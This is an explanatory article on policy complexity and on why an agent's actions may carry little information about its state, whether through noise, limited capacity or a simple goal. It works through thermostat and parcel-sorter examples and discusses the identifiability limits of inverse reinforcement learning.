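# Noise, limited capacity or a simple goal: why an agent's actions may depend little on its situation

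## What does it mean for behavior to carry little information about the state?

An agent, in the broad sense common in economics and computer science, is anything that acts on its surroundings, such as a person, a mouse, a robot, a computer program or a household device. Some agents act in much the same way whatever their surroundings. Learning exactly what situation such an agent faces hardly helps an observer predict its next action, and in that sense its behavior carries little information about the state. The agent may be choosing noisily. It may be unable to use more information about its situation, or doing so may take too much effort. Or it may have a goal for which most of the situation doesn't matter.

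People usually infer what someone wants by watching how their actions change with circumstances. A commuter who takes an umbrella only on wet days presumably wants to stay dry. A commuter who takes it every day, or on days that seem to follow no pattern, reveals much less about what she wants, because she may be forgetful, never look at the forecast, or just like carrying it. The same difficulty arises for psychologists who study people and animals, economists who estimate preferences from choices, and engineers who want to know whether a trained AI system has the aim they intended.

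### A thermostat and its policy

A thermostat that switches a heater on or off once an hour is a simple example of an agent. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here a cold room or a warm one, and the *action* is what the agent does, here heater on or heater off. The agent's *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A working thermostat turns the heater on with probability 1 when the room is cold and 0 when it is warm.

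Averaging the policy over all states gives the *marginal action distribution*, p(a), which is how often the agent takes each action overall. If the room is cold half the time, a working thermostat runs the heater half the time, so p(on) is 0.5.

A *reward function* is a set of numbers that represents the agent's goal. To keep a house comfortable, a designer might give one point for every hour in which the heater is on in a cold room or off in a warm one, and zero otherwise. This is the intended reward, and the device in the hallway may or may not behave as if it served it.

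Now suppose two other thermostats hardly react to the temperature. One is erratic and turns the heater on in 60 percent of cold hours and 40 percent of warm ones. The other is idle and turns it on in 6 percent of cold hours and never in warm ones. Neither keeps the house comfortable, and knowing the temperature helps little in predicting whether either one will turn the heater on.

### Measuring the dependence in bits

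Information theory, the mathematics of communication, supplies a way to put a number on this. It starts from *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an observer is about something. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain entropy as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out the answer. One question settles the toss of a fair coin, so the toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. For an agent's actions the formula is

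H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the actions. H(A) is high when the agent spreads its choices evenly and low when it nearly always does the same thing.

*Conditional entropy*, H(A|S), is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, after the observer has learned the state. The drop from one to the other is the *mutual information* between states and actions:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

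Timme and Lapish illustrate the idea with a pair of linked coins. Each coin looks fair on its own, but the two land the same way up 80 percent of the time. Seeing one coin cuts the uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to about 0.7, so each carries about 0.3 bits of information about the other.

Cognitive scientists call I(S;A) the agent's *policy complexity*. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, treat a policy as a communication channel, with the state going in at one end and the action coming out at the other; policy complexity is then the amount of information about the state that gets through. An equivalent formula, which Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, use, shows where the bits come from:

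I(S;A) = Σ p(s) Σ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / p(a)].

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. The fraction in brackets is the probability of an action in this state divided by its overall frequency. If the policy is the same in every state, every such fraction equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and policy complexity is 0. With N actions to choose from, policy complexity cannot exceed log₂ N bits (Liu and Gershman, 2025, *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*). For a heater with two settings, the limit is 1 bit.

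Policy complexity measures how much information an agent's actions carry about the state, not how much the agent computes. A program that computes for an hour and then gives the same answer whatever its input has a policy complexity of zero. From here on, *low-information behavior* means only behavior with low policy complexity.

With the room cold half the time, the three thermostats come out as follows.

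| Thermostat | Heater on when cold | Heater on when warm | Entropy of the action | Entropy left once the state is known | Policy complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 100% | 0% | 1.00 bit | 0.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Erratic | 60% | 40% | 1.00 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Idle | 6% | 0% | 0.19 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.03 bits |

The erratic and idle thermostats have the same policy complexity to two decimals, but for different reasons. The erratic one's actions vary unpredictably within each state, so H(A|S) is high and learning the temperature removes almost none of the uncertainty about what it will do. The idle one nearly always does the same thing, so H(A) is low and there is little uncertainty to remove. Mutual information cannot exceed H(A), so it stays low for the idle thermostat even if the rare exceptions track the state perfectly.

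Real agents can combine the two. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, Gershman and Lak (2024) studied mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen a striped pattern had appeared on. They describe an animal with low policy complexity as both more random in its choices and perseverative, meaning that it falls back on the action it takes most often overall.

The measured value also depends on which state variables the observer counts and which states the agent visits. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) averages over the states that the agent reaches by following its policy. A flawless thermostat scores only 0.08 bits in a room that is cold one hour in a hundred.

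### Three causes, and why it matters which one is at work

We can't tell from a value in bits what caused it. Timme and Lapish give the example of two neurons that share 0.05 bits of information. Their activity is related to some extent, but we can't tell from the number whether one excites or inhibits the other. Similarly, low policy complexity has three main possible causes, and the value alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

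A noisy agent has a state-dependent goal and the information it needs, but its actions only loosely follow the value of its options. One example is a thermostat with a worn relay that sometimes fails to open or close.

*Limited capacity.* The agent cannot use more information about the state to choose its actions, or the penalty for using more would exceed the reward gained. A thermostat that reads its sensor once a day to save battery is an example. Wu and Sims imposed such a penalty on simulated agents that had to cross small grid worlds containing holes or a cliff. The larger the penalty for each bit of policy complexity, the simpler the agents' policies became and the less reward they collected. The remaining state-specific behavior was concentrated near the hazards and the goal, where a wrong step loses the most reward.

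If an agent has a simple goal, its reward function ignores most features of the state, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring them too. For example, some thermostats have a frost setting, which leaves the heater off unless the pipes are in danger of freezing. Suppose the idle thermostat is on that setting, and the 6 percent of cold hours in which it heats are exactly the freezing ones. It then makes no mistakes in protecting the pipes. But to an observer who records only "cold" and "warm", it heats in some cold hours and not in others for no visible reason. Once the observer counts "freezing" as a separate state, the apparent randomness vanishes and the measured policy complexity rises from 0.03 to 0.19 bits, the full entropy of its actions. Economists who estimate preferences from choices often make a similar assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat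 and Rust, 2026) explains that an agent may follow a fixed rule and still look random to an observer who sees only part of what the agent sees.

The mouse example suggests that limited capacity can produce both erratic and monotonous behavior, and an agent that does not care which of several actions it takes may well vary them at random. We therefore can't assume that erratic behavior means noise or that monotonous behavior means a simple goal.

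The cause matters because different causes need different remedies. If the cause is noise, averaging over repeated attempts may help. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided the errors of AI models into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. When they averaged the answers of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, over repeated attempts at a set of difficult science questions, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of attempts and the bias did not change. Averaging requires the chance to try again, but many actions cannot be undone. In a long run of actions, each building on the last, noise also tends to accumulate unless something corrects it.

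More resources may ease a capacity limit. Lai and Gershman had 200 people learn which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. Participants had higher policy complexity and earned more reward when they had two seconds to respond than when they had one second on an otherwise identical task. More training or computation might have the same effect on an AI system. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models, and models with a larger budget for reasoning before they answer, performed better. Better performance alone doesn't show that limited capacity was why the other models did worse, though, since a larger model may also be less noisy.

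A wrong or narrow goal is a different sort of problem, because more capability does not remove it. If the frost-setting thermostat gets a new relay and a finer sensor, it guards against frost more reliably, but the house is still cold. Hägele and colleagues worry about the same thing in AI systems whose training objective differs from what the designers intended. As such systems become more capable, their random errors and their departures from the training objective should both shrink, and most of the remaining error would come from the gap between that objective and the intended one. They believed that their tasks were largely free of badly specified objectives, so their experiments do not test this extrapolation.

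So it is risky to guess why an agent's actions depend little on its situation. A designer who mistakes a narrow goal for a lack of capacity will train the system further and make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. A designer who mistakes noise for a goal will look for a goal that doesn't exist.

### Two tools for inferring an agent's goal

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the agent learns to maximize its reward by trial and error. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behavior. It is useful when people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down, such as when teaching a robot to scramble an egg. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and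 scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. A persistent problem is that many reward functions fit the same behavior. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behavior optimal. IRL can rule out especially few reward functions when behavior varies little with the state.

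A *reward-complexity frontier* is the highest average reward attainable at each level of policy complexity, for a given reward function and distribution of states. No agent can be above it, and an agent below it gets less reward than it could at the same policy complexity. The frontier therefore helps to distinguish agents that use little information well from those that use it badly. Gershman and Lai drew the frontier for a learning task to ask whether people with schizophrenia, who adopted simpler policies than healthy volunteers did, were making a reasonable trade between reward and mental effort or failing to find one. The mice that Gershman and Lak studied came close to their frontier, with a median shortfall of 3.1 percent.

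Whether a policy looks wasteful, however, depends on the reward function used to draw the curve. If the reward is for a comfortable house, the erratic thermostat earns 0.60 points an hour, the most that any policy of its complexity can earn, while the idle thermostat earns only 0.53 and looks wasteful. If the reward is for keeping the pipes from freezing without needless heating, the idle thermostat gets a perfect score.

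## How do noise, a capacity limit and a simple goal each produce it?

Suppose a machine sorts parcels by size x (small or large) and destination y (home or abroad). The states are the four kinds of parcel, all equally common. The machine's action is to drop the parcel into one of four bins, one for each kind. The intended reward is 1 point for a bin that matches both features and 0 otherwise. A perfect sorter has a policy complexity of 2 bits, because it takes two yes/no questions to single out one bin of four. A sorter that is noisy, has limited capacity or has a simple goal can end up at 1 bit.

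Sorting is a one-step choice because the bin chosen for one parcel doesn't affect the next parcel. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s,a), is therefore the average reward it brings there. If actions had longer-lasting consequences, Q(s,a) would also have to include later rewards.

### Noise

The standard model of a noisy chooser is the *Boltzmann policy*:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b)),

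where the sum runs over all the available actions b. Economists call it the multinomial logit, and computer scientists call it softmax. The number β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at a very high β the agent nearly always takes the best one. Only differences in value matter: an action worth one point more than another is exp(β) times as likely.

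*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, reviews the two classic ways to derive the exponential. One starts from a rule that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on the other available options. Each option then has a fixed weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the available options' weights. Any positive weight is the exponential of some number, and the Boltzmann policy also assumes that this number is β times the option's value.

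In the other derivation, the agent adds a random error to the value of each action and takes whichever action then looks best. If the errors are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side), the result is the Boltzmann policy. Equivalently, each action has an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, at an average rate of exp(βQ), and the agent takes the action whose clock rings first. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the formula above. Matějka and McKay point out that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason why the errors should follow an extreme-value distribution.

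For the sorter, the matching bin has weight exp(β) and each of the three wrong bins has weight 1. If β is about 2.55, exp(β) is about 12.8, so the sorter picks the matching bin with probability 12.8/15.8, or 81 percent. It picks each wrong bin about 6 percent of the time. At this β, the sorter's policy complexity is 1 bit.

The Boltzmann formula describes noise in choosing, but noise can enter at other points.

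An agent may have learned the wrong values. If it tried each bin only a few times and was lucky with a bad one, it may choose badly even without any randomness in its choices. The error is in Q, so the agent repeats the same mistake until further experience corrects it. Agents with different luck make different mistakes, so their pooled choices look noisy even though each agent's error is consistent.

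An agent may also misperceive its situation. Suppose the sorter misreads each of the two labels 10 percent of the time, independently, and then picks the best bin for what it read. It too is right 81 percent of the time, but it gets only the size wrong in 9 percent of cases, only the destination wrong in another 9 percent, and both wrong in 1 percent. Errors of perception like these depend on which states look alike. The three wrong bins are equally bad, so a Boltzmann sorter, whose errors of choice depend on what the actions are worth, would pick each of them equally often.

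An agent may also lapse occasionally. It picks the best action most of the time, but now and then it ignores both the state and the values and acts at random. Programmers sometimes build in this rule, called epsilon-greedy, to make a learning system try new things. Lapses can look just like Boltzmann noise when all mistakes are equally bad. But if one of the wrong bins earned half a point, a Boltzmann sorter with β = 2.55 would choose it about 3.6 times as often as one that earned nothing, while a lapsing sorter would choose the two equally often.

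### A capacity limit or an information price

An agent with limited capacity can behave unpredictably even without any of these kinds of noise. The economist Christopher Sims developed this idea to explain why people and firms react slowly and irregularly to publicly available news. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that an agent's actions depend on what it observes only through a communication channel of finite capacity, which limits the mutual information between the two. Economists already had other explanations for slow reactions, such as the cost of changing a price. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, argued that a capacity limit could explain both the slowness and the irregularity with far fewer free parameters. He noted that most people come across much more economically relevant information every day than they respond to.

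Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, brought a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The usual mathematics of that field finds the policy with the highest reward without accounting for the information needed to carry it out. A simple organism or a very small robot may do better with a policy that gets slightly less reward but needs much less information. Tishby and Polani therefore weighed future reward against the information that an agent's future decisions require, over whole sequences of actions.

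For a one-step choice, the agent with an *information price* maximizes

Σ p(s) Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − (1/β) I(S;A).

The first part is the average reward. The second is policy complexity multiplied by a penalty of 1/β, so a high β now means a small penalty on information. This penalty is per nat, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits, because the exponential function uses natural logarithms.

To find the best policy, consider moving a little probability toward action a in state s. This adds Q(s,a) to the reward for each unit of probability moved. It also changes policy complexity, by ln[π(a|s)/p(a)] per unit. (Both changes also carry a factor of p(s), which cancels.) The charge is therefore high for an action that the agent takes much more often in this state than it does overall, and negative for one that it takes less often here than overall. At the best policy no such move can pay, so reward minus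 charge must be the same for every action that the agent uses in state s:

Q(s,a) − (1/β) ln[π(a|s)/p(a)] = c(s).

Solving for π(a|s), and choosing c(s) so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(a|s) = p(a) exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b p(b) exp(βQ(s,b)).

This is the Boltzmann policy with one addition, the factor p(a), which pulls the agent toward the actions it takes most often overall. The agent isn't free to set p(a) separately, because p(a) must equal the average of the agent's own policy over the states:

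p(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s).

So the policy and p(a) depend on each other. Matějka and McKay, who derived this result for choices among a finite set of actions, found no general closed formula for p(a). A computer can find p(a) by starting from a guess, working out the policy, averaging the policy to get a new p(a), and repeating until p(a) stops changing. This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Liu and Gershman used to compute optimal policies.

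The extra factor, p(a), changes which actions an agent takes. A Boltzmann agent sometimes takes every action, however bad, but an agent penalized for using information never takes an action that is worse than some other action in every state, because p(a) for that action falls to zero. The two also respond differently to duplicates. Suppose a traveler has no preference between the train and the bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half of its buses red and the other half blue. If red bus and blue bus count as separate actions of equal value, a Boltzmann traveler now takes a bus two times out of three, which is absurd because only the paint has changed. Matějka and McKay show that a traveler who is penalized for using information, and knows that the two buses are equally good, still takes a bus half the time.

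The factor p(a) drops out when the agent has no reason to favor any action before it looks at the state. In the parcel example, each bin is right a quarter of the time, so p(a) is 1/4 for every bin and cancels, leaving the Boltzmann policy. The best policy for an agent limited to 1 bit is to be right 81 percent of the time and spread its errors evenly, as the noisy sorter does when β is 2.55. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) proved a more general equivalence in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*: for a given set of prior beliefs and a suitable measure of information cost, costly information can reproduce a wide class of models with noisy evaluation.

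A manager with limited attention has only partial information, and so may act differently on two occasions when the facts are the same. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) notes that Sims's approach derives this random choice, whereas other models assume random perceptions from the start. The agent also gets the partial information most valuable for its decision, while an agent with a faulty sensor can't choose what information it gets. In *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention* (2014), Luo and Young compared an agent whose observations contain noise from outside with one that divides up a limited capacity. When they fixed the ratio of signal to noise for the first and the capacity for the second, the two agents behaved identically with one variable to follow, but differently with several.

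### A fixed ceiling or a price

A *capacity limit* is a fixed ceiling on I(S;A), the amount of information the agent can use. A penalty on information instead lets the agent use as much as the extra reward justifies. The two lead to the same formula because the usual way to solve a problem with a ceiling is to replace the ceiling with a penalty per unit of information, then adjust the penalty until the agent uses exactly the permitted amount. Economists call the adjusted penalty a shadow price, meaning the extra reward that one more unit of capacity would bring. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) proves that the two problems match in this way for an agent with a fixed default behavior.

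For the parcel sorter, β = 2.55 corresponds to deducting about 0.27 points for each bit the agent uses. If the agent ignores the parcels, it uses no bits and earns 0.25 points on average. If it uses 1 bit, it earns 0.81, or 0.54 after the deduction. If it uses the full 2 bits, it earns 1 point, or 0.46 after the deduction. The best amount to use is therefore 1 bit.

On a single task, then, an observer can't tell a ceiling on information from a penalty for each bit used, but the two agents behave differently when the task changes. If a correct bin now earns 2 points, the agent with the ceiling still has 1 bit and is still right 81 percent of the time. Its β has to halve, to about 1.28, to keep it there. For the agent with the penalty, each bit now takes away half as much relative to the reward, so it uses about 1.84 bits and is right 98 percent of the time. A noisy agent whose β stays fixed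 improves in the same way.

Charging for information by the bit is an assumption that suits some situations better than others. It is natural if the agent learns by asking yes/no questions at a fixed cost each. It breaks down in an example from Sims, in which the head of a drug company might order a clinical trial of a new medicine, ask a focus group which of two packages it prefers, or step outside to see whether it's raining. If both answers to each question were equally likely beforehand, each answer is worth one bit, but the three clearly differ in cost. Sims meant the theory for information that is already freely available to the agent but difficult to turn into action.

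### The agent's default

We can think of p(a) as a default, the way the agent acts before it has taken in anything about the current state. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) describe an agent that starts with a default of this kind, a habitual behavior p₀(a), and incurs a penalty for changing it. They assume that the penalty depends only on the probabilities involved, that the penalties for successive steps add up, and that less probable outcomes carry a larger penalty. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, with 1/β as the conversion rate between information and reward. The best policy is then proportional to p₀(a) exp(βQ(s,a)).

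This p₀(a) comes from outside the problem and can be any distribution. If it is uniform, the result is the Boltzmann policy. If the agent instead chooses the default that minimizes its average penalty, that default is its own average behavior, and the result is Matějka and McKay's formula. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies*, made the same comparison between training methods for AI systems. (This Sims is a cognitive scientist, Chris R. Sims.) A popular method at the time rewarded a system for being unpredictable within each state, which amounts to adding (1/β) H(A|S) to its reward and leads to a Boltzmann policy. Malloy and colleagues subtracted (1/β) I(S;A) instead. Since I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S), their system got the same bonus for unpredictability within a state but was also penalized for the overall variety of its actions, H(A).

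### A simple goal

An agent with a *simple goal* can have low policy complexity without noise or a capacity limit. Its reward function depends only on certain features of the state, f(s). Two states with the same f(s) offer the same rewards, so they have the same set of best actions, A*(s). If that set always contains a single action, the optimal policy depends only on f(s), and the agent's actions carry no more information about the state than f(s) does.

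Suppose the sorter's actual reward is 1 point for a bin of the right size, whatever the destination. For a small parcel there are two best bins, small-home and small-abroad, and the goal gives no reason to prefer either. The agent needs some way to break the tie. If it falls back on a default p₀(a), its policy is

π(a|s) = p₀(a) / Σ_b p₀(b) for the actions in A*(s), and 0 for all others,

where the sum now runs only over the best actions. A sorter with a firm habit always uses the home bins. One with a uniform default tosses a coin. Either way the bin reveals the size of the parcel and nothing about its destination, so policy complexity is 1 bit.

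But a simple goal does not guarantee simple behavior. The sorter could break its ties by looking at the destination and putting every parcel in the right bin. This policy would be just as optimal, with a policy complexity of 2 bits. To argue from a simple goal to low-information behavior, we must also assume that the agent doesn't break ties using features it has no use for. Even a tiny penalty on information would be enough to ensure this. Malloy and colleagues note that among policies with equal reward, an agent trained with an information penalty will favor the one that uses the least information.

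The tiny penalty on information doesn't determine which habit the agent ends up with. Matějka and McKay show that if two actions give the same reward in every state, the agent can shift probability between them freely without loss. For the size-only sorter, always using the home bins and tossing a coin each time are equally good, and both require exactly 1 bit of information.

### Four sorters with one bit each

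The table scores each sorter by the intended reward, which counts both features.

| Sorter | I(S;A) | H(A) | H(A given S) | Correct bin | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, β = 2.55 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 81% | Even across the three wrong bins |
| Ceiling of 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 81% | Even across the three wrong bins |
| Cares only about size, always uses home bins | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | Right size, parcels for abroad in a home bin |
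| Cares only about size, tosses a coin for destination | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 50% | Right size, wrong destination in either direction |

The noisy sorter and the limited one have the same policy, so no amount of watching them on this task would tell them apart. The sorter that always uses the home bins is easy to recognize because it always chooses the same bin in a given state. The coin-tossing sorter matches the noisy one on all three information measures, but it can be distinguished because it never puts a parcel into a bin of the wrong size, which the noisy sorter does with about one parcel in eight.

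The scores differ so much because a bit can be used in different ways. Matějka and McKay make a similar point with a traveler who doesn't know whether either of two buses is fast. One bit is enough to learn everything about one bus and nothing about the other, or to get imperfect information about both. Which is better depends on the payoffs. When the reward requires both features to match, spreading the bit over all four kinds of parcel earns 0.81 points, and using it all on size earns 0.50.

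### When states are unequal and β falls to zero

The noisy and limited sorters coincide because all four kinds of parcel are equally common. Suppose instead that 70 percent of parcels are small ones for home addresses and the other three kinds make up 10 percent each. With β still at 2.55, a noisy sorter and one with an information penalty of 1/β are both still right 81 percent of the time on average. But the noisy sorter is right 81 percent of the time on every kind of parcel, while the penalized sorter is right on 99 percent of the common parcels and only 40 percent of the rare ones. When it gets a rare parcel wrong, it usually puts it in the small-home bin. This bias comes from p(a), and experimenters have since looked for it in people. The penalized sorter also uses less information, about 0.35 bits against 0.63 for the noisy one.

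As β falls toward 0, the noisy sorter's choices approach pure chance, with each bin getting 25 percent of every kind of parcel. The other sorter moves toward its default, the action that is best on average. Here that is the small-home bin, which earns it 0.70 points even if it never looks at the parcel. It already puts everything in that bin once β drops below about 1.95, which corresponds to a deduction of about 0.36 points per bit of information, because no information then raises the score by more than the deduction. A noisy sorter with β at 1.9 gets almost the same score, being right 69 percent of the time, but it still uses all four bins.

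If no single action is best on average, as with four equally common kinds of parcel, the two policies are identical for every β above 0, and both sorters approach a random choice among the bins as β falls toward 0. At β = 0, the agent penalized for using information is indifferent among all policies that ignore the state, so it could put every parcel in the same bin.

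## Can a single policy be read in all three ways?

When some kinds of parcel are more common than others, a noisy sorter and a sorter with an information price make different mistakes if both have the same reward function. But an observer who is trying to infer an agent's goal doesn't know its reward function. She can choose a reward function to fit each explanation, and so explain the same policy by noise, by an information price or by indifference. She can do this for any policy that gives every action some probability in every state, as long as she watches the agent in only one environment. More data of the same kind would not help, because all three explanations fit even if she knows π(a|s) exactly.

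### Three reward functions for one policy

To explain the policy by noise, pick any β above 0 and set

R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + c(s),

where log is the natural logarithm and c(s) is any number that depends only on the state. In a one-step choice the value of an action is just its reward, so a Boltzmann agent gives each action the weight exp(βR(s,a)), which equals π(a|s) exp(βc(s)). The factor exp(βc(s)) is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights, and π(a|s) is left. A Boltzmann agent with this reward function behaves exactly as the observed agent does. On this account the agent's frequent actions are the ones it values most, and its rare ones are mistakes.

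Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a similar result for sequences of actions, where each action affects the next state. Their agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable within each state, which again leads to a Boltzmann policy. The reward is the same as above except that c(s) becomes v(s) minus the discounted average of v over the possible next states, where v can be any function of the state. They explain this freedom by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers, but the policy determines only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

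To explain the same policy by an information price of 1/β, set

R(s,a) = (1/β) log[π(a|s)/p(a)] + c(s),

where p(a) is how often the observed agent takes each action overall. An agent with an information price weights each action by p(a) exp(βR(s,a)), which again equals π(a|s) exp(βc(s)), so we get π(a|s) back as before. For this agent we also have to check p(a), because its default must be the average of its own policy and must be the best default available. The average is right by construction. For the rest, Matějka and McKay derive a condition that must hold for every action the agent uses:

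Σ p(s) exp(βR(s,a)) / [Σ_b p(b) exp(βR(s,b))] = 1.

With the reward we just constructed, the fraction for each state equals π(a|s)/p(a), and its average over states is p(a)/p(a) = 1. The problem of choosing a default is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, and a default that meets the condition for every action is optimal.

Any policy can be read as indifference without calculation, because a reward of zero everywhere, R(s,a) = 0, makes every policy optimal. If the agent never makes mistakes but has some chance of taking each action in every state, this is essentially the only reward function that fits. The agent must find all the actions in a state equally good, so its reward can vary only from state to state. A goal that ignores some features of the state but not others makes some actions worse than others, and an agent that never makes mistakes wouldn't take those. Such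 a goal can therefore explain the policy only with some added noise.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of experiments can rule out indifference, because an agent that doesn't care what happens may do anything, including behaving just like an agent with a goal.

Still, indifference is a weaker explanation than the other two, because it is consistent with the observed policy but doesn't predict it. The erratic thermostat, for example, heats somewhat more often when it is cold. If its reward is zero everywhere, it must be using the temperature to break ties. Even a tiny penalty on information would rule that out, and indifference could then explain only policies with zero complexity. So the lower the policy complexity, the less we have to attribute to tie-breaking, and the more natural it is to suppose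 that the agent is indifferent.

### A liking for an action, or a habit

The reward functions inferred under noise and under an information price differ by (1/β) log p(a), which doesn't depend on the state. An observer who assumes noise will therefore see a standing liking for whatever the agent does most often. Matějka and McKay write the policy of an agent with an information price in just this way, as a Boltzmann policy in which each action's reward gets a bonus:

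π(a|s) ∝ exp(β[R(s,a) + α(a)]), with α(a) = (1/β) log p(a).

The bonus is never positive, since p(a) is at most 1, but only differences in the bonus between actions affect the choice. The bonus depends on the agent's prior beliefs and the penalty per unit of information, not on the action's value in the current state.

The readings disagree most about an agent that ignores the state completely. Suppose a thermostat heats in 6 percent of hours, whatever the temperature. Then π(a|s) equals p(a), and the logarithm of their ratio is zero. The reward inferred under an information price is therefore the same for both actions, as it is under indifference, so the thermostat has a habit but no detectable preference. Under noise with β = 1.1, the same record implies that the reward for heating is about 2.5 points an hour lower than the reward for not heating.

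An observer can sometimes tell whether there is a bonus. Matějka and McKay suppose that an analyst knows what each action leads to in each state, but not how much the agent values it. In their example, two actions both yield a mug in one state and both yield a pen in another. A Boltzmann agent that values only the goods would take the two actions equally often. If an agent takes one action twice as often as the other in both states, there is a bonus attached to the action itself. But the observer can't tell from these data whether the bonus comes from costly information or from a taste for the action, for instance because its button is closer to hand.

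### Only the product of β and reward shows in behavior

Both the Boltzmann policy and its counterpart with a penalty on information depend on β and R only through the product βR, so multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions three times as often as the worse one. The better action may be worth 1 point more to an agent with β = 1.1, or 10 points more to one with β = 0.11. We therefore can't tell from the policy alone whether the agent cares a little and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses clumsily.

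The same holds when information is costly. Matějka and McKay note that multiplying all payoffs by some factor has the same effect as dividing the unit cost of information by that factor. Fosgerau and colleagues therefore set the unit cost to 1 in their proofs without loss of generality.

For an agent that never errs, the scale of the reward doesn't affect behavior. Amin and Singh compare it to counting in dollars or in cents: an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states has the same incentives as one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Rescaling a noisy agent's reward does change its behavior, unless β changes by the inverse factor. An observer can recover the relative sizes of reward differences, for example that the agent regards one mistake as twice as bad as another. But the observer can't tell how much the agent minds either mistake without an independent measure of β.

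*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a Boltzmann policy determines the reward function closely enough to rank all policies in the agent's environment correctly. The theorem assumes, however, that the agent is a Boltzmann agent.

When βR is zero, noise and indifference produce the same behavior. If an agent takes all its actions equally often in every state, β may be zero, so that it chooses at random, or R may be zero, so that it has no reason to prefer any action.

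### An example with two states

A small example shows how large the error can be. An agent sees one of two numbered states and picks one of two numbered actions. It earns 1 point if the numbers match and nothing otherwise. Let exp(β) = 3, so that β is about 1.1 and a matching action gets three times the weight of a mismatched one.

If the two states are equally common, p(a) cancels as it did for the parcels. A Boltzmann agent and an agent penalized for using information are then each right 3/(3 + 1) of the time, or 75 percent.

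Now let state 1 occur 60 percent of the time. Nothing changes for the Boltzmann agent. For the agent with an information price, solving Matějka and McKay's condition gives

p(1) = (0.6 × 3 − 0.4)/(3 − 1) = 0.7.

In state 1 it therefore takes action 1 with probability 0.7 × 3/(0.7 × 3 + 0.3) = 0.875. In state 2, where action 1 is wrong, it takes that action with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 3) = 0.4375. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.4375 = 0.7, as required.

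Like the parcel sorter with an information penalty, this agent is right more often in the common state (87.5 percent of the time) than in the rare one (56.25 percent). Its overall score is still 75 percent, the same as the Boltzmann agent's.

Suppose an analyst watches the agent with an information price in the 60/40 environment. She knows that β is log 3 (about 1.1), but she assumes that the agent is merely noisy. In state 1 the agent takes action 1 seven times as often as action 2, so she infers that action 1 is worth log 7/log 3 = 1.77 points more there. In state 2 it takes action 2 only about 1.29 times as often as action 1, so she infers an advantage of 0.23 points for action 2. The true advantage is 1 point in both states. She has therefore attributed to the agent a nonexistent preference for action 1 worth 0.77 points, or about three quarters of the value of a correct answer.

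| Explanation | Inferred advantage of action 1 in state 1 | Inferred advantage of action 2 in state 2 | Predicted use of action 1 in states 1 and 2 if both become equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.77 points | 0.23 points | 87.5% and 43.75% |
| Information price | 1 point | 1 point | 75% and 25% |
| Indifference | 0 points | 0 points | No prediction |

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake. If the agent is really a Boltzmann agent, it takes action 1 in 55 percent of all cases. An analyst who assumes a penalty on information will correct for a habit the agent doesn't have, and will infer that it dislikes action 1 by about 0.18 points.

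If the analyst set the rewards herself and is sure that the agent cares about nothing else, the lopsided errors are evidence of a penalty for using information. Experimenters who vary how often each state occurs rely on this inference. Without that certainty about the rewards, the errors can't show whether such a penalty exists, because a Boltzmann agent with its own preference for action 1, worth 0.77 points, would make exactly the same choices in this environment.

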